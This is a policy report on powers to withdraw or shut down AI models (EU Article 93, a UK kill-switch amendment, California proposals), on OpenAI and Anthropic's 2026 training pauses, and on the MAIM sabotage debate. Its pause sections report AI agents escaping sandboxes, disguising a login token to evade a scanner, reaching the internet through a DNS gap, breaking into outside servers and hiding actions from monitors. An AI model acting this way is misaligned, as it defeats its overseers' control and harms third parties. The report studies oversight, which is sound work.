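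*Article 93* of the EU's AI Act, as published online by the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, lets the Commission make three kinds of request to a model's provider "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission may ask the provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which mostly concern documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU. It may also ask the provider to take steps to reduce a danger, or to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

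For AI systems, the Act defines withdrawal as stopping further supply, and recall as getting back or disabling what customers already have. The two have much the same effect if customers can reach a model only through its provider's interface. If customers have downloaded the weights, the provider can take the model off its website but cannot recall the copies.

Withdrawing or recalling a model is the most drastic measure, but it has the vaguest trigger. The European Commission can request steps to reduce a danger only after it has evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern" of a *systemic risk*, roughly a risk from a highly capable model that could affect the whole EU market or society at large. The paragraph on withdrawal and recall doesn't mention an evaluation or a risk.

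A court would probably not read it so literally. The Act's preamble, reproduced by Springlex (2024), describes withdrawal and recall as ways of enforcing a provider's obligations, so the Commission would probably have to show a breach or an identified risk. EU law also generally requires authorities to choose the least onerous measure that would work. A company ordered to withdraw a model over late paperwork would therefore have a strong case against the order, but it might have to go to court.

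### What must come before a withdrawal

The AI Office can ask a provider for documents and, if these are not enough, test the model or have independent experts test it. The Office may, but need not, hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the Commission requests a measure. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

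Such a procedure would have helped in the American dispute of June 2026. Anthropic made several promises to the government when it got its models back, and outsiders could not tell whether officials had demanded them. Under Article 93, binding commitments require a formal decision and must address a systemic risk, so officials would find it harder to add unrelated demands.

Although the power is worded as a "request", the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply. The fine can be up to 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

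Providers also have the procedural rights in Article 18 of an older EU regulation on product safety checks. The authority must state its exact grounds and tell the provider how to appeal. It must normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond before acting. In an urgent case it may act first, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. The provider can challenge a binding decision in the EU's General Court, although filing a case does not suspend the decision.

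Article 79 gives national authorities a separate power over AI systems that endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. This power is more gradual than the one in Article 93. The authority must first evaluate the system. If the system breaks the rules, the authority gives the company at most fifteen working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. The authority restricts or bans the system only if the company fails to act. Other member states and the Commission then normally have three months to object.

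The choice between the two powers can affect many bystanders. If a hospital's patient-sorting program made dangerous mistakes, a national authority could remove it and leave the underlying model alone. If the Commission withdrew the model, every product in the EU that depended on it could stop working, including those that had caused no trouble.

Both powers apply only to the EU market, so a model that its provider withdrew in Europe could keep running in the United States. The research model behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face was never on sale, so it could not have been withdrawn from the market. The Commission could have acted against GPT-5.6 Sol, but few of those agents ran on it.

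The Commission and the EU's courts have had little time since August to establish what "necessary and appropriate" means. Until they do, a provider can't know how serious a problem must be before it risks losing the European market.

### A British switch for data centres

The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill extends the security duties of companies that run essential services and brings large data centres under the same rules. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed adding a power to deal with AI emergencies. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists eleven other sponsors, including Labour and Conservative MPs. Control AI, a group that campaigns for stricter regulation, also backed the amendment.

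The clause would only allow ministers to create the power through regulations, so a government that disliked the idea could choose never to make them.

To use the power, the Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer network had suffered a security or operational failure, that an AI system had caused or contributed to it, and that the failure posed a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The American AI Kill Switch Act has a much lower threshold, since a coding agent altering a test might count as a covered incident.

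The AI system must also be available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to organisations that run essential services. As currently worded, the power would not help against an AI still in development, which has no such users and may not have compromised anything. Andrea Miotti, the head of Control AI, nevertheless argued that it would also help if somebody were developing a superintelligent AI in Britain, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*.

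Once the trigger is met, the minister could shut down either the AI system or the whole data centre. Melanie Ward, a Labour MP who spoke for the clause, told the House of Commons that it "includes proportionality and accountability". The text has several rules on accountability but no test of proportionality, and it does not require the minister to try stopping the AI system first. Courts might require some proportionality under human rights law. A data centre may also host computers used by hospitals and banks, so switching it off could cause the disruption to essential services that the power is meant to prevent.

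The drills are probably the best part of the proposal. Data-centre operators would have to install shutdown equipment, have a secure channel for receiving orders, and hold regular drills to practise carrying them out. A drill could reveal, before an emergency, that nobody knows which machines a hospital depends on. The secure channel would also make a forged order less likely to succeed.

After a shutdown, the operator would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before restarting. Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, the clause gives the operator a way to resume operating, but it does not specify who decides whether the steps are good enough. The minister would have to send Parliament the order and the reasons for it within seven days, and try to arrange a debate in both Houses.

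### Who could go to the High Court?

Ward also told the House that any operator given an order would have an immediate right to a High Court review, but the clause, reprinted in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), is narrower.

An operator that failed to install the equipment or hold the drills would commit an offence. Regulations could allow officials to close an operator's premises, turn off its systems or take other action needed to control an emergency if the minister reasonably believed that the operator had committed this offence or might be about to. The special route to the High Court covers only these enforcement measures. The court could confirm, change or cancel them and order compensation.

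An operator that obeyed a shutdown order would have to rely on ordinary judicial review, in which judges examine whether a decision was lawful and seldom award damages. Its remedy would therefore be weaker than that of an operator suspected of breaking the rules. This is probably a drafting mistake, and it would be easy to fix.

Officials could also use the enforcement powers to get around the trigger. Read literally, the clause would permit regulations that let officials close a data centre for missing a drill, even without an AI emergency. A minister who lacked evidence of a catastrophic risk might find it easier to prove that a data centre had missed a drill.

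### What the government offered instead

The Commons debated the clause on 16 June, four days after the American letter to Anthropic. Ward cited the letter as evidence that even the Trump administration, which was not known for regulating technology heavily, had felt it necessary to act. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, cited it as an example of what can happen when a country depends on foreign suppliers. Sobel's clause would not address her concern, because a switch in a British data centre cannot restore a model that the US government has cut off.

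Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible, replied that the Bill already had a suitable power. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network/Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records him saying that ministers could direct a regulated organisation if an actual or threatened compromise of its network endangered national security. They could, for instance, make it "cease using and isolate an AI model". He agreed to meet Sobel and Ward but did not accept the clause.

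Narayan's example is much narrower than shutting down a data centre. If a model endangered an electricity company's network, the company would have to disconnect the model, and everyone else could keep using it. But disconnecting one customer would do little against a model attacking many networks from outside.

The government has since proposed to widen the Bill's powers. By late August, its proposed amendments in the House of Lords included "vendor-related directions", which would let a minister restrict an organisation's use of another company's products or make the organisation disable them (UK Parliament, *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*, 2026). The Liberal Democrat MP David Chadwick had proposed a similar power in a committee debate in February, which would have let ministers order organisations to remove, disable or modify hardware and software (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause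 43*, 2026).

Such a power would resemble the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, but with better safeguards. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and must name the customer, the vendor and the products concerned. The minister must consult both companies first where practicable, whereas Anthropic had no hearing before its designation. But the minister may skip the consultation and leave out the reasons if national security requires it, and may forbid the customer to reveal that the order exists. The vendor could then lose a customer without learning why. The minister can issue an order before any incident has happened, because a risk to national security that "could arise" is enough.

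The list also includes a clause by the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones. It would let the AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced models, set safety standards for some frontier systems and inspect them. If a system failed to meet the standards and threatened essential services, the institute could require its provider to suspend it. The standards would give providers advance notice of the requirements, which Rozenshtein thought was missing from the American letter. The clause leaves the appeal procedure to later regulations.

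### California's recommendations

In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order asking a group of experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws and to consider how companies and the state could shut down dangerous models. Two years earlier he had vetoed a bill requiring developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but AI agents had since attacked governments, banks and private companies.

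The recommendations of 18 November would require developers of large AI systems to show that they can shut their models down in an emergency. State officials could also order an immediate shutdown. According to CalMatters, this power would apply when companies refuse to contain a system that has gone wrong.

That condition is a valuable limit because the company would get the first chance to solve the problem with a milder measure. However, a company can fail to contain a system without refusing to. When OpenAI shut down the models behind the Hugging Face attack, it overlooked one version. During the attack, it did not know that the agents were its own, so it had nothing to refuse. If legislators want the power to cover such cases, they will have to include developers that try and fail, and developers that do not know they have a problem.

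The word "refuse" could cause arguments too. If a developer maintains that the problem is minor, as in the dispute over Fable 5, a California official would have to decide whether disputing the danger amounts to refusing to contain it.

Faster reports and independent tests could help to settle such disputes. The experts want companies to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. Under that deadline, OpenAI would have had to report the July attack by 22 July instead of 4 August. They also want the state to license auditors and to consider assigning them to companies. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies that choose them. An auditor assigned by the state would have less reason to play down a danger, but might be more inclined to please officials who want to act.

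The recommendations would also let the state limit the use of AI to design new AI, according to the announcement published by Random Lengths News. Officials could then restrict a research method without first showing that any particular model had caused harm. Some experts consider the method dangerous in itself, but a law should treat this as a separate power with its own trigger, so that officials cannot use one emergency to justify restricting a whole field.

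A Californian order could also affect people far outside the state. If a developer in San Francisco had to shut down a model completely, its customers in Texas and Germany would lose access too, whereas an order under the EU's Article 93 would not affect users outside Europe. A governor might reasonably reply that the model's dangers also extend beyond the state.

Legislators could introduce bills once they returned to Sacramento on 7 December. Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to put "real shutdown authority into law". Experts can advise, but only a statute can determine how long an order lasts, whether the state must try the least restrictive measure first, and what happens once the danger has passed.

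### The three powers compared

| | EU, Article 93 | UK, Sobel's clause | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law | Proposal that the government has not accepted | Advice to the legislature |
| Trigger | "Necessary and appropriate" | Reasonable grounds to believe that AI contributed to a failure posing a catastrophic risk | An emergency in which the company refuses to contain its system |
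| Target | A general-purpose model on the EU market | An AI system in use, or the data centre that runs it | An AI system that officials consider dangerous |
| Decider | The European Commission | The Secretary of State | State officials |
| Measures | Compliance, steps to reduce a risk, restriction, withdrawal or recall | Shutdown | Immediate shutdown |
| Duration | No end date in the article | A data centre stays off until its operator has reported the incident and taken steps against a repeat | For the legislature to set |
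| Review | A hearing, afterwards if the case is urgent, and the EU courts | A report to Parliament within seven days and ordinary judicial review. A special High Court route for enforcement measures | For the legislature to set |

The UK clause has the strictest trigger, but its measures are the least targeted. EU law offers a wider choice of measures and gives providers the clearest right to a hearing, but a provider cannot tell from Article 93 alone what would justify withdrawing its model.

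### Should officials act before a judge does?

None of the three jurisdictions would require a judge to approve a shutdown before it takes effect. The main objection to this is that a wrongful order does much of its damage immediately. The American government lifted its controls on Anthropic's two newest models before any court had ruled on those controls. A company that wins in court may still not regain customers who moved to a competitor. Officials may also check their evidence less carefully if they know a judge will see it only months later, or never.

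An attack can be over before a hearing begins. If an authority had given OpenAI ten working days to respond when the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, the period would have ended on 24 July, eleven days after Hugging Face had locked the agents out. A court can sometimes make the state repay money lost through a mistaken shutdown, but it cannot reverse the death of a patient whose hospital equipment failed.

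This is a good argument for letting officials act alone for a few hours or days. It becomes weaker once they have stopped the immediate danger, because a judge can then hear both sides on whether the model should stay off. Urgency is also not a reason to make the company start the court case. A law could require the government to go to court within a few days and let the order lapse if it does not. In the PlugX operation, the FBI had to ask for a new warrant every fourteen days.

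A judge on call could often check an order before it took effect. She could notice that it named no target or had no end date without understanding how the model works. But she would hear only the government's side, and the No-IP case showed how much a judge can miss that way, so the company would still need a hearing soon afterwards. The EU's rules require such a hearing in urgent cases, but the authority that issued the order conducts it.

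Compensation would give officials a reason to be careful even when they act alone. Sobel's clause is unusual because it provides for compensation, although only for enforcement measures. But a minister who could face a bill for hundreds of millions of pounds might hesitate in a real emergency. Paying only when officials had no reasonable grounds for the order would reduce that risk, but a company that lost its business through an honest mistake would then get nothing.

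## How do AI companies limit their own pauses and shutdowns?

OpenAI stopped parts of its own work at least three times in 2026 without being ordered to, and Anthropic also halted some of its tests and training. Like a government mandate, each pause had a trigger, a target and a duration, but the company itself set the terms, carried them out and decided when they no longer applied.

### The model that kept trying

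The first pause concerned a model that OpenAI had built to work alone for very long periods. It had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, and OpenAI let some of its staff use it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model found a better way to train a small language model and had been told to post the result only on Slack. But the public contest it was working on took submissions on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its *sandbox*, a closed-off environment meant to keep it from reaching outside systems, and posted the result on GitHub.

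In another case, a scanner detected a login token and blocked the model. The model split the token in two, disguised the halves and rejoined them later. OpenAI then paused internal use of the model.

Before giving staff limited access to the model again, OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier tasks on which the model had misbehaved, with new monitoring. The monitoring caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be minor. One missed case was a command that would have ended every program the model had permission to end on that machine, had it not timed out. In another, the model tried to enter machines belonging to other employees. An outside reviewer might have taken these cases more seriously.

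The new monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may tell the model to carry on, so the person who wants the result decides whether the alarm was false. The pause also could not undo the post on GitHub. OpenAI closed it quickly, but other contestants had already copied the method, and six later record entries cite it.

### The August pause

OpenAI paused a second time because of the July break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence about Astra, its next flagship model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the delay to Astra on 7 August. OpenAI thought Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A model can reach that level, for example, by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

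OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company first responded to the break-in by stopping frontier models in its research clusters from running wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. The company then let each type of work resume once it considered that work safe.

The company also paused *reinforcement learning* (RL), training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. This pause lasted two weeks and covered only the company's "latest models intended for deployment". The largest planned RL run stayed on hold longer. Smaller-scale training and evaluations continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

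The two-week pause delayed products that OpenAI hoped to sell, so it is harder to dismiss as a gesture that cost the company nothing. It did not apply to the research model behind most of the attackers, which OpenAI had already shut down.

OpenAI's August post gave a vague condition for restarting the large run, with no threshold. The company wanted to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", meaning evidence that its models behaved as intended and accepted human oversight. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that the run had restarted on 28 August, after new safety and security requirements were in place.

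*Path to Astra* contains some encouraging evidence. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to get into surrounding systems 56 percent of the time, while Astra never did. But the run on hold was for future versions of Astra, and the published results did not show how those versions would behave. OpenAI may have had such evidence and kept it private. Without a threshold, outsiders could not tell whether the company had met its condition or replaced it with an easier one.

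### What did "defined broadly" cover?

On 20 September, 23 days after the restart, an agent in a training run got onto the internet, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* describes. The agent had to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using a tool that searched only a stored copy of the web. When the tool returned irrelevant results, the agent tried other search engines and failed. It then found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into internet addresses, and reached a public chatbot.

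After an OpenAI model escaped containment, monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and alerted human reviewers three minutes later, according to an account of OpenAI's report in Beijing Business Today, a Chinese newspaper. According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the company's kill switch failed. OpenAI stopped the run and later decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its "most capable models".

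The broad wording made sense because the agent was not supposed to have internet access, so a pause limited to runs meant to have it would have missed the run that caused the trouble. OpenAI also did not know how many similar gaps it had, and a narrow pause would have been enough only if the company had already found them all.

But the wording left OpenAI to decide what had to stop. "With tool-use" could apply to all three activities or to inference alone. If it applied to all three, a model that was only learning to predict text could have continued training. OpenAI's later announcement that it had resumed RL training and internal inference fits this reading but does not prove it.

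"Most capable models" is just as flexible, because the group it covers changes whenever the company trains a better model, and a slightly weaker model outside the group may still be able to escape. In August OpenAI had used a somewhat clearer threshold when it required its new monitoring for models "of Sol capability or higher", since someone could at least compare a model's test results with those of GPT-5.6 Sol.

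Taken literally, the pause would also have stopped customers' agents from using tools, but it didn't. Beijing Business Today reported that ChatGPT and the public interface kept running because the pause applied only to internal research. OpenAI had an argument for treating its products differently. It claimed on 1 September that their safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, though this claim rests on its own retrospective testing. The definition of the pause should still have included an exemption for customers.

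### Eleven days

OpenAI set two conditions for ending the September pause. It had to confirm that it had closed the gap and carry out more red-teaming. The second condition did not specify what test results would be good enough.

OpenAI used teams of AI agents to attack its own research environments. The agents found unknown software flaws and faulty settings that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. If these agents ran on the models OpenAI had paused, the tests were an unstated exception to the pause. That exception would have been sensible, because a weaker model might have missed these problems.

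OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. In a statement quoted by The Tribune, it reported no way out that agents could easily use undetected. There could still be a way out that is difficult to use, or an easy one that would trigger an alarm. No test can prove that a system has no way out, so some standard like this may be unavoidable. But OpenAI published this description when it already knew the test results.

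OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, with internet access barred, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*. OpenAI put the pause at eleven days, which dates its start to 20 September, when the company stopped the first run. It decided on the wider pause later, so that pause may have been shorter.

The public did not hear about the restart until 23 October. For 22 days, people who relied on OpenAI's announcement would have believed its most advanced training was still on hold.

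### Anthropic's halts

In July and August, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three break-ins. The networks in tests by outside partners had not been properly isolated, and Claude models had reached real companies' servers. One model also uploaded malicious software to a public library of Python code. Two of the affected companies did not notice the break-ins until Anthropic warned them, according to Beijing Business Today.

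Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk RL environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. It described these measures in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Beijing Business Today adds that the company paused training it did not consider essential and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work.

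Pausing external evaluations followed fairly closely from the trigger, because the break-ins had happened there. Pausing the training environments went further, but similar faults could have existed there too. Again, the company defines what counts as "higher-risk" and "essential", so an environment that Anthropic rated as low-risk would have kept running even if it had the same fault.

Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had appeared to reject a slowdown. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that the company had insisted its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need one. The two positions can be reconciled, because a developer can stop risky tests while keeping its main models on schedule. But they make it hard to know what a company means when it announces or rules out a pause.

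### What the companies promise

| What stopped | What continued | How long it lasted | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff use of OpenAI's long-horizon model | Other models | OpenAI gave no dates | 20 July, several weeks after access began to return |
| RL training of OpenAI's latest models intended for deployment | Smaller-scale training and customer products | Two weeks | 18 August, apparently after it had ended |
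| OpenAI's largest planned RL run | Smaller-scale training and customer products | Until 28 August | 18 August, while it was still on hold |
| Training, evaluation and tool use of OpenAI's most capable models | ChatGPT and the public interface | Eleven days by OpenAI's count | 25 September, and its end on 23 October |
| Anthropic's higher-risk RL environments | Training that Anthropic considered essential | Several weeks | 31 August |

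OpenAI promises to slow or stop work on "systems we find ourselves unable to sufficiently safeguard", and cites the August pause as an example of keeping that promise. OpenAI itself decides when the promise applies, and "sufficiently" has no fixed meaning. The promise can therefore cover dangers nobody foresaw, such as an agent finding a gap in DNS filtering, but proving that OpenAI has broken it would be hard.

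Anthropic once committed, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause training powerful models if their capabilities surpassed the company's ability to control them. Axios notes that Anthropic rolled this commitment back in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic reasons that if one developer stopped to implement safety measures while others carried on, the careful developer would fall behind and less careful ones would be the first to build the most dangerous systems. A company might also break an absolute promise to stop if it came under pressure, in which case admitting in advance that the promise is conditional is at least honest.

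Transformer titled its article on the change "The end of voluntary pauses". The new condition removes the promise to pause when it is most needed. If two companies are level, neither has a significant lead, so neither has to stop, however dangerous their models are. Each can also cite the other as its reason for continuing.

OpenAI's pause in August was a small test of Anthropic's argument. OpenAI had no agreement that its rivals would also pause, and by 1 September it was preparing to release Astra. It could evidently pause for a few weeks without losing its position, but a company that had to wait a year for a safety problem to be solved might lose it. None of the pauses in 2026 lasted nearly that long.

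### Who decides, and who can check?

OpenAI's posts attribute the pauses to "we", without naming the executive or committee that decided on them. The August post is more specific about individual alarms. If the monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are "expected to pause the activity". This rule is better than the one for the long-horizon model, because work stops when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI has not published a comparable rule on who may restart training across the company.

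A White House official told Axios that the US government knew about the delay to Astra because OpenAI had voluntarily informed it. To verify a pause rather than rely on the company's word, a regulator would need to see records of the jobs running on the company's computers and know that the records were complete.

METR and Redwood Research had unusually close access to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Each group sent one researcher, who could examine internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. The researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the researchers that it had since patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

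The review examined the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July. OpenAI was expanding that system during the visit and later cited the expansion as one of the safeguards that let training resume. The review therefore could not confirm that the expanded system was good enough, and it did not check whether training had stopped. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive details.

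Gina Neff, who directs a technology centre at the University of Cambridge, called OpenAI's August announcement "the case for safety by press release", according to tbreak. She asked whether voluntary safeguards work without government oversight. The analyst Zvi Mowshowitz was "very happy to see" the pause but said the details and follow-through mattered. Both are right, because the pause apparently interrupted valuable work, but outsiders still had to rely on OpenAI's account of it.

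### Did the pauses widen or narrow?

The stated scope of OpenAI's pauses grew during the year. The first withdrew one model from the staff who were using it, and the September pause covered tool use by all of the company's most capable models. Each larger pause followed a new incident and a new decision, so the growth was not scope creep. It was closer to openly authorised escalation, although OpenAI itself gave the authorisation.

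Within each episode, the restrictions mostly narrowed over time. OpenAI began with a broad stop in July and gradually restored work, and it resumed training within eleven days of the September pause. In Mogadishu, by contrast, every clash gave the UN another reason to keep hunting Aidid. A company that stops its own training bears the cost of every day of delay. OpenAI says that its security work after July caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the inference being monitored. Axios points out that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to list their shares.

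It is much harder to show that commercial pressure ended any pause early. OpenAI never took its products offline and set no measurable conditions for restarting. But it delayed Astra and permanently abandoned the September run, even though the training was already penalising the agent for its escape. It says it prioritised safety and alignment research when moving work to the more secure environments, which a company that only wanted its next product sooner would not do.

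A company can legitimately end a pause because it has repaired a fault, but from outside this looks the same as giving in to investors. Telling the two apart would require internal records of who asked to restart, what evidence they had and whether the safety staff agreed.

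## Could sabotage of a rival state's AI project stay limited to the project?

OpenAI could pause its own training because it controlled the machines. A government that fears another country's AI project does not control its machines, but it can negotiate or try to damage the project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of such damage could prevent a dangerous race.

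They fear a race for *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds people at almost every intellectual task. If only one state had it, that state might develop weapons no rival could resist, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. Other powers would therefore probably try to disable the project before it succeeded. The three call the resulting standoff *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of Mutual Assured Destruction.

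### How the threat is supposed to work

Under MAIM, a state would sabotage a rival's AI project before it was finished, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. If the United States and China each expect the other to sabotage a bid for dominance, neither has much reason to start one.

The attacks escalate in steps, which gives the rival a chance to back down at each one. A state begins with espionage, moves on to covert sabotage and open cyberattacks, and then physically attacks data centres. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from MIRI, a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, points out that the last step is wider hostilities against assets unrelated to AI. It calls this a change from *deterrence by denial*, which makes a project likely to fail, to *deterrence by punishment*, which makes its owner suffer even if it succeeds. *AI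 Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) puts the destruction of chip supply chains among the extreme steps.

As a mandate, MAIM has a purpose and a target, but its trigger is loosely defined. The main example of a trigger is an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. The attacking government would decide for itself whether a recursion had begun, and no outside body would review the decision. The sabotage would stay limited only if the attacker could see the rival's project, damage it without damaging much else, and make the rival understand that the attacker intended to go no further.

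### Can anyone see the project?

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, object that AI development has no moment as hard to mistake as a missile launch. A country can enlarge its data centres and training runs gradually, without ever giving its rival an obvious reason to act.

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spies who count chips and data centres may learn little about a rival's progress, because a better algorithm can matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with its R1 model in January 2025, although the US had been watching China's AI industry for years. Arnold also imagines a false alarm, in which China stockpiles chips for a national cloud service and the US sabotages it. Fear of missing a breakthrough makes this mistake more likely,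 since a government may prefer an unnecessary attack to permanent defeat.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility would make any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. They note that the US has never said exactly what would provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack.

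The first reply is fair, but it doesn't make the target any clearer. An attacker who cannot tell where a project ends will be tempted to hit more of it, whatever caused the uncertainty. The comparison with the power grid is weaker, because a state that attacks a grid knows it is attacking someone, while a company that automates a little more of its research each month may not know it is approaching a foreign government's red line. In July 2026 OpenAI took days to discover that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, and a foreign intelligence service would normally know less about those agents than OpenAI did.

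Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that the threat of sabotage could persuade a rival to accept them. MIRI finds this circular, because a state needs inspections to monitor a project and cannot credibly threaten a project it is unable to monitor. To get inspections, the state might have to threaten something else the rival values, which would widen the target before anyone had attacked a data centre.

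### Can an attacker damage only the project?

Hendrycks and Khoja consider today's projects easy to sabotage because the most advanced ones need billions of dollars of hardware in buildings whose size and heat make them hard to put underground, and because security at most AI companies is lax. But damaging a project is easier than stopping it. MIRI expects a developer who notices interference in a training run to go back to an earlier saved version. Wildeford and Delaney add that the owner can rebuild a destroyed data centre or move the training elsewhere.

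MIRI's essay also draws on tabletop exercises in which players representing the US and China repeatedly sabotaged each other's projects. Both projects slowed down, but neither stopped. The essay acknowledges that the sample is small. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr reaches a similar conclusion about physical attacks. He thinks neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

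Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful without being decisive. The rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and might choose a less dangerous way to develop AI. If it carried on anyway, other states would at least know its intentions and could consider "sober next steps".

This may be right about deterrence, but if so, the sabotage is less likely to stay small. An attack that merely delays the project leaves the attacker with the same fear and a reason to escalate. MIRI thinks a delay would hardly deter a state pursuing world dominance, so the threat would probably have to extend beyond AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes another route to escalation, in which projects become resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, and only the threat of missiles remains.

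### Would the rival recognise restraint?

Suppose the US interrupts one Chinese training run and intends to do nothing else. For the conflict to stay limited, China has to believe this, even though the same intrusion could be preparation for a larger attack. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear policy review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so a Chinese leader planning limited sabotage would face the same uncertainty about how Washington would respond.

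Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM does not require the victim to know who attacked it, because the risk of sabotage deters by itself. This is hard to reconcile with their other argument, that a state can use early attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. An anonymous attack may discourage investment, but it is a poor warning, because the victim may blame a software fault or the wrong country, and it cannot know what the attacker wants it to stop doing.

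Mazarr had already criticised MAIM with two colleagues at RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). They warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side would study the other almost to the point of paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states would consider sabotage anyway, and that agreed escalation ladders and regular talks would make it less chaotic.

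A dispute in 2026 gave a small indication of how a rival might see such a ladder. A report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, discussed what the US could do if China developed *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that matches human reasoning, first. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, its lead author, Jacob Stokes, discussed sabotage and cyberattacks before bombing, which he considered the most dangerous option. Global Times' *Military strikes on China’s data centers?*, an editorial in a Chinese state-run newspaper, focused on the bombing and called such talk "indistinguishable from terrorism". An angry editorial is weak evidence of what China's leaders would do in a crisis, but the order of the options does not seem to have reassured the newspaper.

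CNAS (2026) also questions the fear that drives MAIM. It argues that a country with AGI would not automatically become dominant, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power at a reasonable cost. If governments came to share this view, they would have less reason to attack at all.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China will expect superintelligence in American hands to leave it almost powerless. If so, he sees a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks will delay American development by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the US will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. These are one analyst's guesses, but they imply a serious possibility that China would attack and the US would not back down.

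### Iran's centrifuges and Iran's scientists

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. Attacks on that programme have destroyed machines and killed scientists.

Stuxnet, a malicious program that security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged *centrifuges*, the machines that enrich uranium, at an Iranian plant. Most accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has acknowledged it. It was unusually selective: it infected many computers but damaged only particular equipment. MIRI estimates that it reached only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have affected.

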